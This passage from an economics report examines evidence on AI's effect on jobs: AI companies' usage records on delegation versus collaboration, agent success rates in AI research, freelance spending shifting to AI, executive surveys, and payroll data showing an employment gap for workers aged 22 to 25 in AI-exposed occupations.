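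Other companies classify use differently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) distinguishes messages that ask for information or advice from messages that ask ChatGPT to produce something. Requests to produce something made up about 40% of all messages and 56% of those about work. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) classified 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot twice, by what the user was trying to do and by what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is trying to operate a printer and the AI is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. If the AI replaced anyone in those conversations, it was probably a colleague who would have given the advice, not the user.

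The index matches requests to occupations by task, so a shop owner who asks Claude to draft a contract appears under a lawyer's task. The index therefore also doesn't distinguish a lawyer who uses AI from a client who uses AI instead of a lawyer, and only the client has replaced paid work outright. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) linked to usage records for its June report, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. In the same survey, 27% of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

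### From chat to agents

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that users delegated tasks to Claude in about 50% of chat conversations. The figure was 77% for businesses using Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. Collaboration accounted for 52% of chat conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

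Business delegation fell sharply over the same three months. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how the index classifies workflows, so it is poor evidence that businesses began to supervise Claude more closely. The March report from Anthropic (2026) shows only a slight rise in collaboration among API users.

The chat figures also exclude work that moves to other products. Suppose an office delegates tasks to AI in 50 of its 100 monthly chats. A year later, it delegates in 47 of 100 chats and in 80 of the 100 agent sessions it now also runs each month. Its chats have shifted slightly toward collaboration, but delegation has risen from 50% to 64% of its total AI use.

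Anthropic's June report compares Claude Code, its programming agent, with chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. It rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kind of work, and the rest because they used it for different work. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

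Among sessions that used the mid-sized Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so its much more frequent use of Anthropic's most capable models does not fully explain the gap. The product's design may lead people to delegate more, or people who already like to delegate may choose it. Either way, how much people delegate depends partly on habit and software, so it does not directly measure what the model can do.

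OpenAI's records show a more abrupt change among its own staff. The Next Web reports that nearly 98% of employees now use the company's agent, Codex, up from roughly 40% in August 2025. It also points out that OpenAI both sells Codex and measures its success. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens that employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. Counting tokens makes agents look more dominant than counting tasks would. For example, if an agent session generates 500 times as many tokens as a chat, agents that handle half of the requests produce 99.8% of the tokens.

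More than 70% of Codex users outside OpenAI had delegated at least one task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Someone who did this once counts as much toward that figure as someone who does it every day.

### Why delegation is not the same as replacement

Delegating one step of a job to AI can make the person who does the other steps more valuable, as in the O-ring models, and collaborating with AI can speed up work so much that a firm needs fewer people. The table compares two law firms that adopt AI in different ways.

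| | Firm A delegates one step | Firm B collaborates on the whole review |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's time per contract | falls from 2 hours to 1.5 | falls from 2 hours to 1 |
| Contracts per month | rise from 100 to 150 | stay at 100 |
| Total lawyer hours | rise from 200 to 225 | fall from 200 to 100 |

The index would record delegation at Firm A, where lawyers' work grows, and collaboration at Firm B, where it halves. The amount of work changes differently at the two firms because of the time saved and how customers respond, neither of which appears in a transcript.

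Anthropic's June report found that in conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about tasks from the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as closer to helping workers than displacing them, since people stay involved in the most valuable tasks. But Anthropic compared these conversations with other conversations, not with the same work done without AI. A user who spends half an hour and 13 turns on a document that used to take two hours is closely involved and has still saved three-quarters of the labor.

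AI may save the labor of someone who isn't in the conversation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report on its own research staff, describes a drop in traffic on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams noticed fewer people at their help sessions, and one stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. A researcher who debugs an experiment with an agent would count as collaborating, even though the agent has taken over part of a colleague's job. Nobody lost a job in this account, because the colleagues had other work to do.

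In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, people who delegated more to AI expected it to do more of their tasks within a year, but were also more optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right about their own prospects and still need fewer assistants. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. The sample leans heavily toward programmers and managers.

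### AI research as a test case

AI companies monitor their own research departments more closely than any other workplace. The November report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Tasks that researchers handed to agents | Completed without human help |
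|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (August 1 to October 18) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% (August 1 to October 18) |

AI's performance varies more by kind of work than by task length, so length alone is again a poor guide to what AI can do.

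OpenAI's September report used an earlier method, which left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fail at 30, this method gives a success rate of 57%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The report also counted tasks as successes when people had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

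Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, counted how many of its code changes needed human help. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code in October 2026, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes, and AI handled only about 12% alone. The work therefore looks much more automated when measured by who wrote the code than by how many changes needed a person.

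Reports differ on whether using AI makes AI research faster overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration. METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

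Even a doubling would not show how well agents substitute for researchers, because agents might be doing the researchers' work or handling other tasks so that researchers get more done. One result in OpenAI's November report is closer to a direct comparison. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their agents, so in their judgment six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. The question was hypothetical and was about losing agents altogether, so the answer measures the perceived value of agents as a whole but does not show how a team would respond to a change in their price.

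### The tasks people never hand over

OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, while Google DeepMind's 12% is a share of all code changes. The two figures could reflect the same level of automation. For example, if researchers gave agents a quarter of their tasks and the agents finished 46% of those alone, agents would finish 11.5% of all tasks alone.

Researchers are selective about which tasks they give to agents. By the break-even rule for freelance projects, if a task would take $300 of a researcher's time, and having an agent attempt it and checking the result costs $60, the task is worth handing over only if the agent's chance of success is above 20%. Researchers who judge this well keep the tasks that agents are very unlikely to complete, so the agents' success rate on the remaining tasks overstates what they could do across the whole job.

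A cheaper agent can lower the measured success rate while doing more of the work. Suppose agents' chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If researchers hand over every task with a chance above 20%, agents succeed at 60% of them. If the cost of an attempt and its check then falls to $15, researchers hand over every task with a chance above 5%, and the success rate falls to about 53%.

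A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the overall success rate. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the delegated tasks, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. This may have happened, since OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in monitoring among agents' work between January and August. Agents were also taking on more complex tasks, which would have lowered the rate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the doubling from 23% to 46% is not a reliable measure of how much the agents improved.

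Some work hardly appears in the records. OpenAI sorts research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and high-level planning accounts for a very small fraction of the tokens its agents produce. This suggests that agents do little of the planning, but it isn't conclusive, because a decision to drop a project takes few words whether a person or an agent makes it.

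A fixed test can measure how AI does on work that people rarely hand over to it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars of computing. The test covers only one technique, but it comes from the part of research where the 46% figure is least informative.

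### What the records would need to include

Usage records would be much more informative about substitution if they also included the minutes of human time each task takes, the amount of rework, the share of output that nobody reviews, and the price of a finished task.

The companies would need to record human minutes and rework together, because an agent's success rate alone doesn't determine how much time it saves. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task alone 46% of the time, and a researcher spends 10 minutes writing the request and 15 checking the result. If a failed attempt is worthless, the researcher does the whole task after each failure, and the average human time is 122 minutes, a saving of 32%. If a failed draft halves the remaining work, the average is 74 minutes, a saving of 59%. The companies would also need the time that similar tasks took before AI, and a list of tasks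 that nobody gave to an agent. They could get the list by asking a random sample of employees to write down everything they did in a day.

The amount of output that nobody reviews matters because checking can become the bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in interactive use at the company were working about six hours for each hour that employees worked. OpenAI's research department counted 3.1 agent workdays per human workday that month. Neither ratio measures how much human work the agents did, since an hour of an agent's time may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. But the volume is already hard to supervise. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

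An employee who has five hours to read agent output that would take 20 hours to read leaves at least three-quarters of it unread. The agent may be reliable enough that nobody needs to read its work, in which case it has replaced the person in that task, or the employee may be letting mistakes through. Companies could find out which by having someone check a random sample of the unread work.

Finally, measuring σ requires a price per finished task. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes notes that the increase can reflect more activity, more expensive models or changes in how the agents behave, so we can't tell from daily spending whether a finished task became cheaper. With a price per task, economists could use a price cut on an unchanged model to estimate σ, in place of random discounts.

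## Company spending and staffing after AI adoption

Unlike records of AI usage, a company's payments can show what it stopped buying. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, customers of the American expense-management company Ramp cut the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms by almost four-fifths, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic grew from zero to almost 3%. Yet studies of firms that adopted AI find almost no change in the number of employees. One reason for the difference is that firms can stop hiring freelancers much more easily than they can cut staff. Another is that AI probably caused only part of the drop in freelance spending.

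### Freelancers and AI in the same accounts

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Ryan Stevens of Ramp examines card payments and bank transfers by thousands of companies from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens counts payments to seven online platforms, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, as freelance spending, and payments to OpenAI or Anthropic as AI spending. The sample includes only firms that paid a freelance platform in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

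Freelance platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66% in the fourth quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used one of these platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Stevens tests whether the firms that relied most on freelancers also turned most to AI. The study groups firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022, then compares each group's change in spending with that of the firms that relied on freelancers least. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all firms equally, such as a weak economy.

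In the most exposed firms, where freelancers had received at least 75% of spending, the freelance share fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed firms, and the AI share rose by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that these firms added $0.03 of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelancers. In the next group, where freelancers had received 50% to 75% of spending, the freelance share fell by 2 points and firms added $0.30 of AI spending per dollar cut.

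Stevens thinks the true value lies between $0.03 and $0.30. Neither number is precise. The $0.30 is statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, not $0.03, and the study's reported 20- to 25-fold saving also implies $0.04 to $0.05.

### Other reasons for the drop

The most exposed firms had begun to rely less on freelancers before ChatGPT was released. Their freelance share was significantly higher in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022. Stevens acknowledges this but says the later drop is much larger and more persistent.

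But the way the study groups firms could produce a large, lasting drop in the freelance share of spending even without AI. A firm that spends 75% of its money on freelance platforms is unusual, and probably young or small. Suppose it spends $12,000 a quarter, including $9,000 on freelancers, then rents an office and buys equipment, which raises its total to $60,000. Its freelance share falls to 15% although it pays freelancers as much as before. A share that starts at 5% can't fall nearly as far, so comparing the two kinds of firm does not remove the problem.

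Part of the decline is probably also ordinary turnover, because some customers leave any service over three years and the sample excludes firms that started using freelancers after early 2022. A group of firms chosen in the same way several years earlier would show how much. Freelance spending eventually fell in dollars as well as in share, but its quarterly growth turned negative only by the third quarter of 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release.

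AI's limited abilities at the time are another reason for doubt. In October 2025, just after the data end, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and agents working alone completed 20% to 40% of the much simpler jobs in the Upwork experiment. AI alone could hardly have taken over four-fifths of freelance work, though employees using AI could have taken over more of it.

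Firms also bought AI for other purposes. The AI share of spending rose by more than five times as many points as the freelance share fell, so most AI spending can't have replaced freelancers unless AI cost more than they did. The two exposure groups also suggest this. At $0.30 of AI spending per dollar cut from freelance spending, a 2-point cut corresponds to about 0.6 points of extra AI spending. The most exposed firms made cuts more than seven times as large but added only 0.8 points. They should have added much more if firms had bought AI mainly to replace freelancers.

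Other omissions make AI look cheaper than it is. The study leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta because Ramp could not reliably separate their AI products from their other sales. Its data also exclude the engineers and computing infrastructure that some firms need to use AI, and the time other employees spend on it. Suppose a firm stops paying a freelancer $1,000 for a set of articles and pays $30 for AI instead. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends six hours writing instructions and editing, the articles cost $330. The firm saves 67%, but counting only payments to suppliers would put the saving at 97%.

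Freelance spending can fall even when a person still does the job. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that most of them used generative AI. It suggests that once clients use the same tools, they will base the price on the shorter time the work now takes. A client who paid $60 for an article instead of $100, for example, would spend less without replacing the freelancer.

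### Why three cents is not an elasticity

Even a perfectly measured dollar ratio would give the relative cost of AI and freelancers, not the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a freelancer charges $100 for a job that AI does equally well for $3, firms that switch spend $0.03 on AI for each dollar they stop spending on freelancers. That ratio is the same whether firms move one job in a hundred or all of them, and it doesn't show how many more they would move if AI got cheaper.

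The table compares two markets of 1,000 jobs each. Freelancers charge $100 per job in both, and the price of AI falls from $6 to $3.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI does at $6 | 100 | 100 |
| Jobs AI does at $3 | 105 | 400 |
| AI spending per dollar cut from freelancers since before AI | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| σ | 0.08 | 2.6 |

Comparing spending at the end with spending before AI existed would give $0.03 in both markets, even though AI and freelancers are strong gross complements in Market A and gross substitutes in Market B.

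Estimating the elasticity of substitution (σ) requires relative prices that vary while the quality of the work stays the same, but the Ramp study compares firms by how much they relied on freelancers. Prices changed over the period, but so did the quality of the models.

Changes in freelancers' pay could help researchers estimate σ, because only the price of freelancers relative to AI matters for it. Freelance platforms connect clients with workers in many countries, so when one country's currency falls, its freelancers can become cheaper for American clients while the price of AI stays the same. Researchers could then measure how much work clients moved from AI to those freelancers. They would have to separate this from work that clients moved from freelancers in other countries.

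Economists would also need to know how much AI each client used, not just how much it spent. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of AI models. The records show how many tokens each anonymous user buys from each model each day, and how much users spend. With such data, economists could see how use of a model changes when its price falls but the model stays the same. They would still need data on the same users' spending on human work. Ramp's data include this kind of spending for freelancers.

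### What happened on freelance platforms

Replacement is easiest to see on freelance platforms, because each post describes a separate job and a client who no longer needs a person can stop posting. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) compared posts for writing and coding, which they considered easy to automate, with posts for jobs that need more manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the automatable jobs had fallen by 21% relative to the others. According to The Decoder, the data cover 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and posts fell by 30% for writing and 21% for software and web development.

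The speed of the drop and its concentration in writing make ChatGPT a likely cause. The case is weaker for software, because technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The 21% is also measured relative to manual work, so it would overstate the number of jobs AI replaced if some clients used the money they saved on writing to commission more manual work.

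Many job posts never lead to paid work, so a drop in posts does not necessarily mean an equal drop in paid work. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that employers on Freelancer.com, another large platform, posted 1.1 million jobs in fiscal 2024 and paid over $130 million, with an average of about $335 per completed job. These figures imply that about a third of posts led to a completed job. If AI mostly replaced requests that clients would have abandoned anyway, freelancers would lose less work than the drop in posts suggests.

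Other studies also find losses in actual work. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that employment and earnings fell among Upwork freelancers in exposed categories. *“Generate” the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that freelance markets shrank where language models could do the work, but that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the drop in demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation at 20% to 50%. Demand for AI-specific work rose over the same period.

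The most recent study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), comes from OpenAI and Upwork and compares how common 63 kinds of work are in ChatGPT conversations and in Upwork posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. The changes in 43 of the 63 categories fit simple substitution, meaning that a category's share of posts fell if people used ChatGPT relatively often for that work and rose if they used it relatively little.

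The fit with ChatGPT use is weaker than it sounds because shares must add up to 100%, so when writing loses share, other categories gain it even if clients post no more of those jobs. ChatGPT use also explains little about the latest changes in programming. Web development lost about 2 points of share between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, more than any other category, though it made up less than 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. Mobile development made up even less of them and gained 2.3 points. Clients may have turned to coding agents for websites, which a count of ChatGPT conversations would miss, or demand for websites may have fallen for other reasons.

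AI also creates some freelance work. Upwork posts that ask for AI skills or for improvements to AI output offer fixed budgets 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates are only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour for such work log 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Chin and colleagues interpret this as clients using AI to attempt larger projects, which would be an output effect. But the study compares different projects, and clients with larger projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

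### What executives report about their own staff

The broadest evidence on staffing comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Around the end of 2025, 78% of US firms and 69% of all firms surveyed used some form of AI. More than 90% of executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years. The average reported effect on employment was close to zero, at −0.09% in the United States, −0.14% in the United Kingdom and +0.32% in Australia.

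The high rate of use makes this result look stronger than it is. The survey counts any use of AI, including robots and image generation, but only 41% of firms used language models to write text. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week. In the US Census Bureau's survey, only 18% of businesses reported using AI in December 2025. A firm that barely uses AI has little reason to change its staffing, even if AI could easily replace its workers.

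The calculation also understates large cuts. Executives chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues count every cut of more than 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that halved its staff because of AI would be counted as cutting 7.5%. This matters little so far because few firms reported large effects, but it could hide much of the change if large cuts became common.

Executives expected more change over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4%, output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. The growth in output would offset about half of the reduction in labor needed per unit of output. US executives expected employment to fall by 1.2%. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

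A separate survey of nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in the United States, found similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large firms and modest growth at small ones. Executives also expected the share of routine clerical jobs to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years, a change that total employment figures would not show.

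The accuracy of these answers depends on how well executives can isolate the effect of AI. In the same survey, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and staffing they attributed to AI imply an increase of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue may rise later. Executives may also overestimate AI's effect.

Newer surveys are more negative. S&P Global reports that the share of firms where AI reduced employment over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share where it increased employment. Its earlier survey found a neutral or slightly positive effect. *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 52% of chief financial officers at large British companies told the accounting firm Deloitte in October 2026 that they expected AI to cut headcount. Both surveys measure the share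 of firms affected, which can be much larger than the share of jobs lost. For example, if half of all firms each cut 1% of their staff, employment would fall by about 0.5%.

### Linking AI use to employment records

Official records of employment and pay don't depend on executives' judgment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked such records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations in which chatbots had become common. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart 2026) describes the effects on employment and pay as "precise zeros" in every occupation, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put them below 1%.

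However, Danish workers saved an average of only 2.8% of their time, so employment would have fallen by less than 3% even if employers had cut jobs to match all the time saved. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not displaced many workers by 2024, but we can infer little from it about what employers would do if AI agents saved half of their workers' time.

Several studies find that firms that adopt AI grow. Aghion and co-authors (2025) find that adoption is associated with higher employment. The Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026) reports stable employment overall, with more hiring of skilled workers at firms that use AI intensively and a decline in simple office work.

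But firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. In the data from Yotzov and colleagues, adopters are larger, more productive and pay more, and their productivity grew faster in 2025. Suppose adopters' staff grew by 6% a year before they used AI and by 4% afterwards, while other firms' staff grew by 1% throughout. A simple comparison would link AI to job growth because adopters still grew faster than other firms, even though their own growth slowed by 2 percentage points. Adopters may also grow by taking customers from competitors, as French firms with robots did, in which case the competitors lose jobs.

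A study by the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank is designed to remove this bias. It covers more than 12,000 firms and predicts each European firm's AI adoption from the adoption rate among similar US firms, so the firm's own success cannot drive the result. According to Rinehart, adoption raised output per worker by 4% without reducing the number of employees. The estimate could still be biased if an industry was booming in both places, because the boom might lead firms both to adopt AI and to hire more people.

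In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) used US Census data to link a mandatory business survey to the tax forms on which employers report each worker's pay. They compared workers in the 10% of occupations most exposed to AI with their colleagues at the same firm in the same year. After the firm adopted AI, the exposed workers' wages grew 2% to 3% more than their colleagues', and the exposed workers were no more likely to lose their jobs.

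The average includes losses at some firms. Of the businesses that used AI, 83% reported no change in the size of their workforce, 10% an increase and 6% a cut. At the firms that cut staff, exposed workers' pay fell by roughly 6% to 7%. The study compares colleagues, so it can't measure how many jobs a firm gained or lost because of AI. The firms in the study adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. Chequer and colleagues have linked newer records for firms that adopted chatbots, but the researchers are waiting for permission to release the results.

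### Why freelancers go first

A company can replace freelancers with AI without changing its own workforce. Hui and co-authors point out in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that employment contracts are rigid and combine many tasks, such as answering emails, attending meetings and dealing with clients. A freelance job is often a single task with a clear result. If AI can write an article, a client may no longer need the freelance writer, but an employee who writes articles still has other work to do. In the task model, the employee's job has more bottleneck tasks.

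How quickly a firm cuts labor also depends on its contracts with workers. A firm that needs a fifth less writing from people can immediately commission a fifth fewer articles from freelancers. If its writers are employees and 10% leave each year, the firm can make the same reduction in about two years by not replacing them. Firms seem to prefer this slower route to layoffs. UK executives who expected AI to reduce their workforce told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

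Employees who use AI may replace freelancers. If a marketing manager uses AI to write product descriptions that the company used to buy from freelancers, the company's freelance spending falls while its own employment stays the same, or rises if the marketing department takes on more work. AI has reduced the human labor in each description, but the remaining work has also moved from a freelancer to an employee.

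Falling freelance spending could be an early stage of a wider replacement of labor, or AI could replace only the tasks that firms can easily separate from a job. Ramp could help distinguish these cases by linking its spending data to payrolls. If the firms that cut freelancers most for AI later hired fewer employees than similar firms, that would suggest wider replacement. If their hiring kept pace, the more likely explanation would be that employees' jobs include bottleneck tasks that AI can't do.

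## Payroll and hiring data by occupation

When firms shrink their staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, this affects people looking for a first job before those who already have one. American payroll records fit this pattern. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations, while older workers showed no comparable gap. Surveys of the whole workforce find almost no effect. Both findings can be correct, because 22- to 25-year-olds hold only about 7% of the jobs in the payroll data. It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused.

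### How exposure studies work

No national record shows who has lost work to AI, so researchers start by scoring each occupation's exposure to it. The most common score comes from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who rated the tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, it scores 0.5.

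Researchers then sort occupations by exposure score, usually into fifths, and compare employment, pay or vacancies before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They use the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened to the more exposed ones without AI. This works only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, and Brookings lists several things that might have, including pandemic over-hiring, remote work and tariffs.

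The scores also differ, with several clerical occupations ranking high on exposure but low on actual use of AI. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, defends the scores because they closely match later use of Microsoft's Copilot, and because scores assigned at random would not predict employment. The second argument is weaker, because a score could predict employment if jobs that need a degree score high and are shrinking for another reason.

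### The gap for workers aged 22 to 25

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

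Much of this shortfall comes from growth in the comparison group. Some young people may have taken a less exposed job instead, and each of them affects the measure twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. If each group has 100 workers and 10 move from the first to the second, the first ends up 18% smaller than the second, although nobody is out of work. In the payroll data, total employment at these ages fell by 1.9%, while employment at all ages grew by about 6%.

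The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative fall of 13%, and data through September 2025 raised the estimate to 16%. Both figures compare jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that changed the firm's hiring in all jobs. The 19% figure doesn't include that adjustment, so it isn't directly comparable with them. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by 4 percentage points over the next eleven months.

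The fall also appears later with the within-firm method. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a note by the same economists, finds that it becomes noticeable only in 2024 and attributes the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. The economists acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that their within-firm estimates became more sensitive to the details of the calculation after they improved how they match job titles to occupations.

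The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* gives growth rates for the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The lab updates it monthly, most recently on October 21, 2026.

| Ages 22–25, change in employment per year | Women, since November 2022 | Women, past year | Men, since November 2022 | Men, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% | −2.5% | −3.1% |
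| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% | +2.7% | +1.1% |
| Difference, percentage points | 5.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Employment in exposed jobs fell faster in the past year than before, but the gap between them and the least exposed jobs narrowed, especially for women, because the least exposed jobs did worse too. The least exposed fifth of occupations contains only 6.4% of the sample's employment, so its growth rate can swing easily. The decline in exposed jobs may also have slowed, though one month of data is too little to establish a change of direction. In *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reports that July employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, compared with 4.3% lower in her June figures.

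### Which adjustments shrink the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for other differences. The table shows, in percentage points, the relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | 95% interval | Firms followed since 2021 |
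|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 | 19 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 | 17 |
| Working from home | 15 | 6 to 24 | 19 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 | −1 to 19 | 6 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 | 5 |

Interest rates were the most popular alternative to AI as an explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that vacancies in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT, as rates were rising. But exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. The available measure of sensitivity does not separate young workers from older ones, so it can't settle whether interest rates were the cause.

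Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the gap more than any other adjustment. It cuts the gap by half or more, and the remainder is too imprecise to rule out zero. The adjustment corrects an error if graduates had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. In the payroll data, a similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree, which is some evidence that education is not the whole explanation.

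The two groups of occupations also diverged during the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were back at roughly their earlier relative position, so their later fall isn't just a return to normal. But the pandemic swings show that factors other than generative AI can change the gap between the two groups.

Evidence from Denmark fits less well with AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age there, but it did not differ between firms that encouraged staff to use AI and firms that did not, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Firms might cut junior hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, in which case their current use of AI would be a poor guide to whether it is the cause.

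### Why national surveys find almost nothing

In May 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, estimated that AI's effect on the average exposed occupation was close to zero. Its employment research uses the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly household survey. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes in its review of the dispute that allowing for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations did not reveal an effect either.

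Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of age group. If 7.4% of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25, as in the ADP sample, a 19% shortfall in their employment lowers the occupation's total by only 1.4%, which a household survey could easily miss. The difference in the ADP data is similarly small when all ages are combined, with employment growing by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves see no widespread displacement.

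The CPS has too few young workers in each occupation to resolve the dispute. Larger surveys allow a rough check, and they show a gap in the same direction but smaller than in the ADP data. Most of that difference comes from schools, health care and government, and some comes from a recent change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the economy, so the 19% is a poor estimate for the country as a whole.

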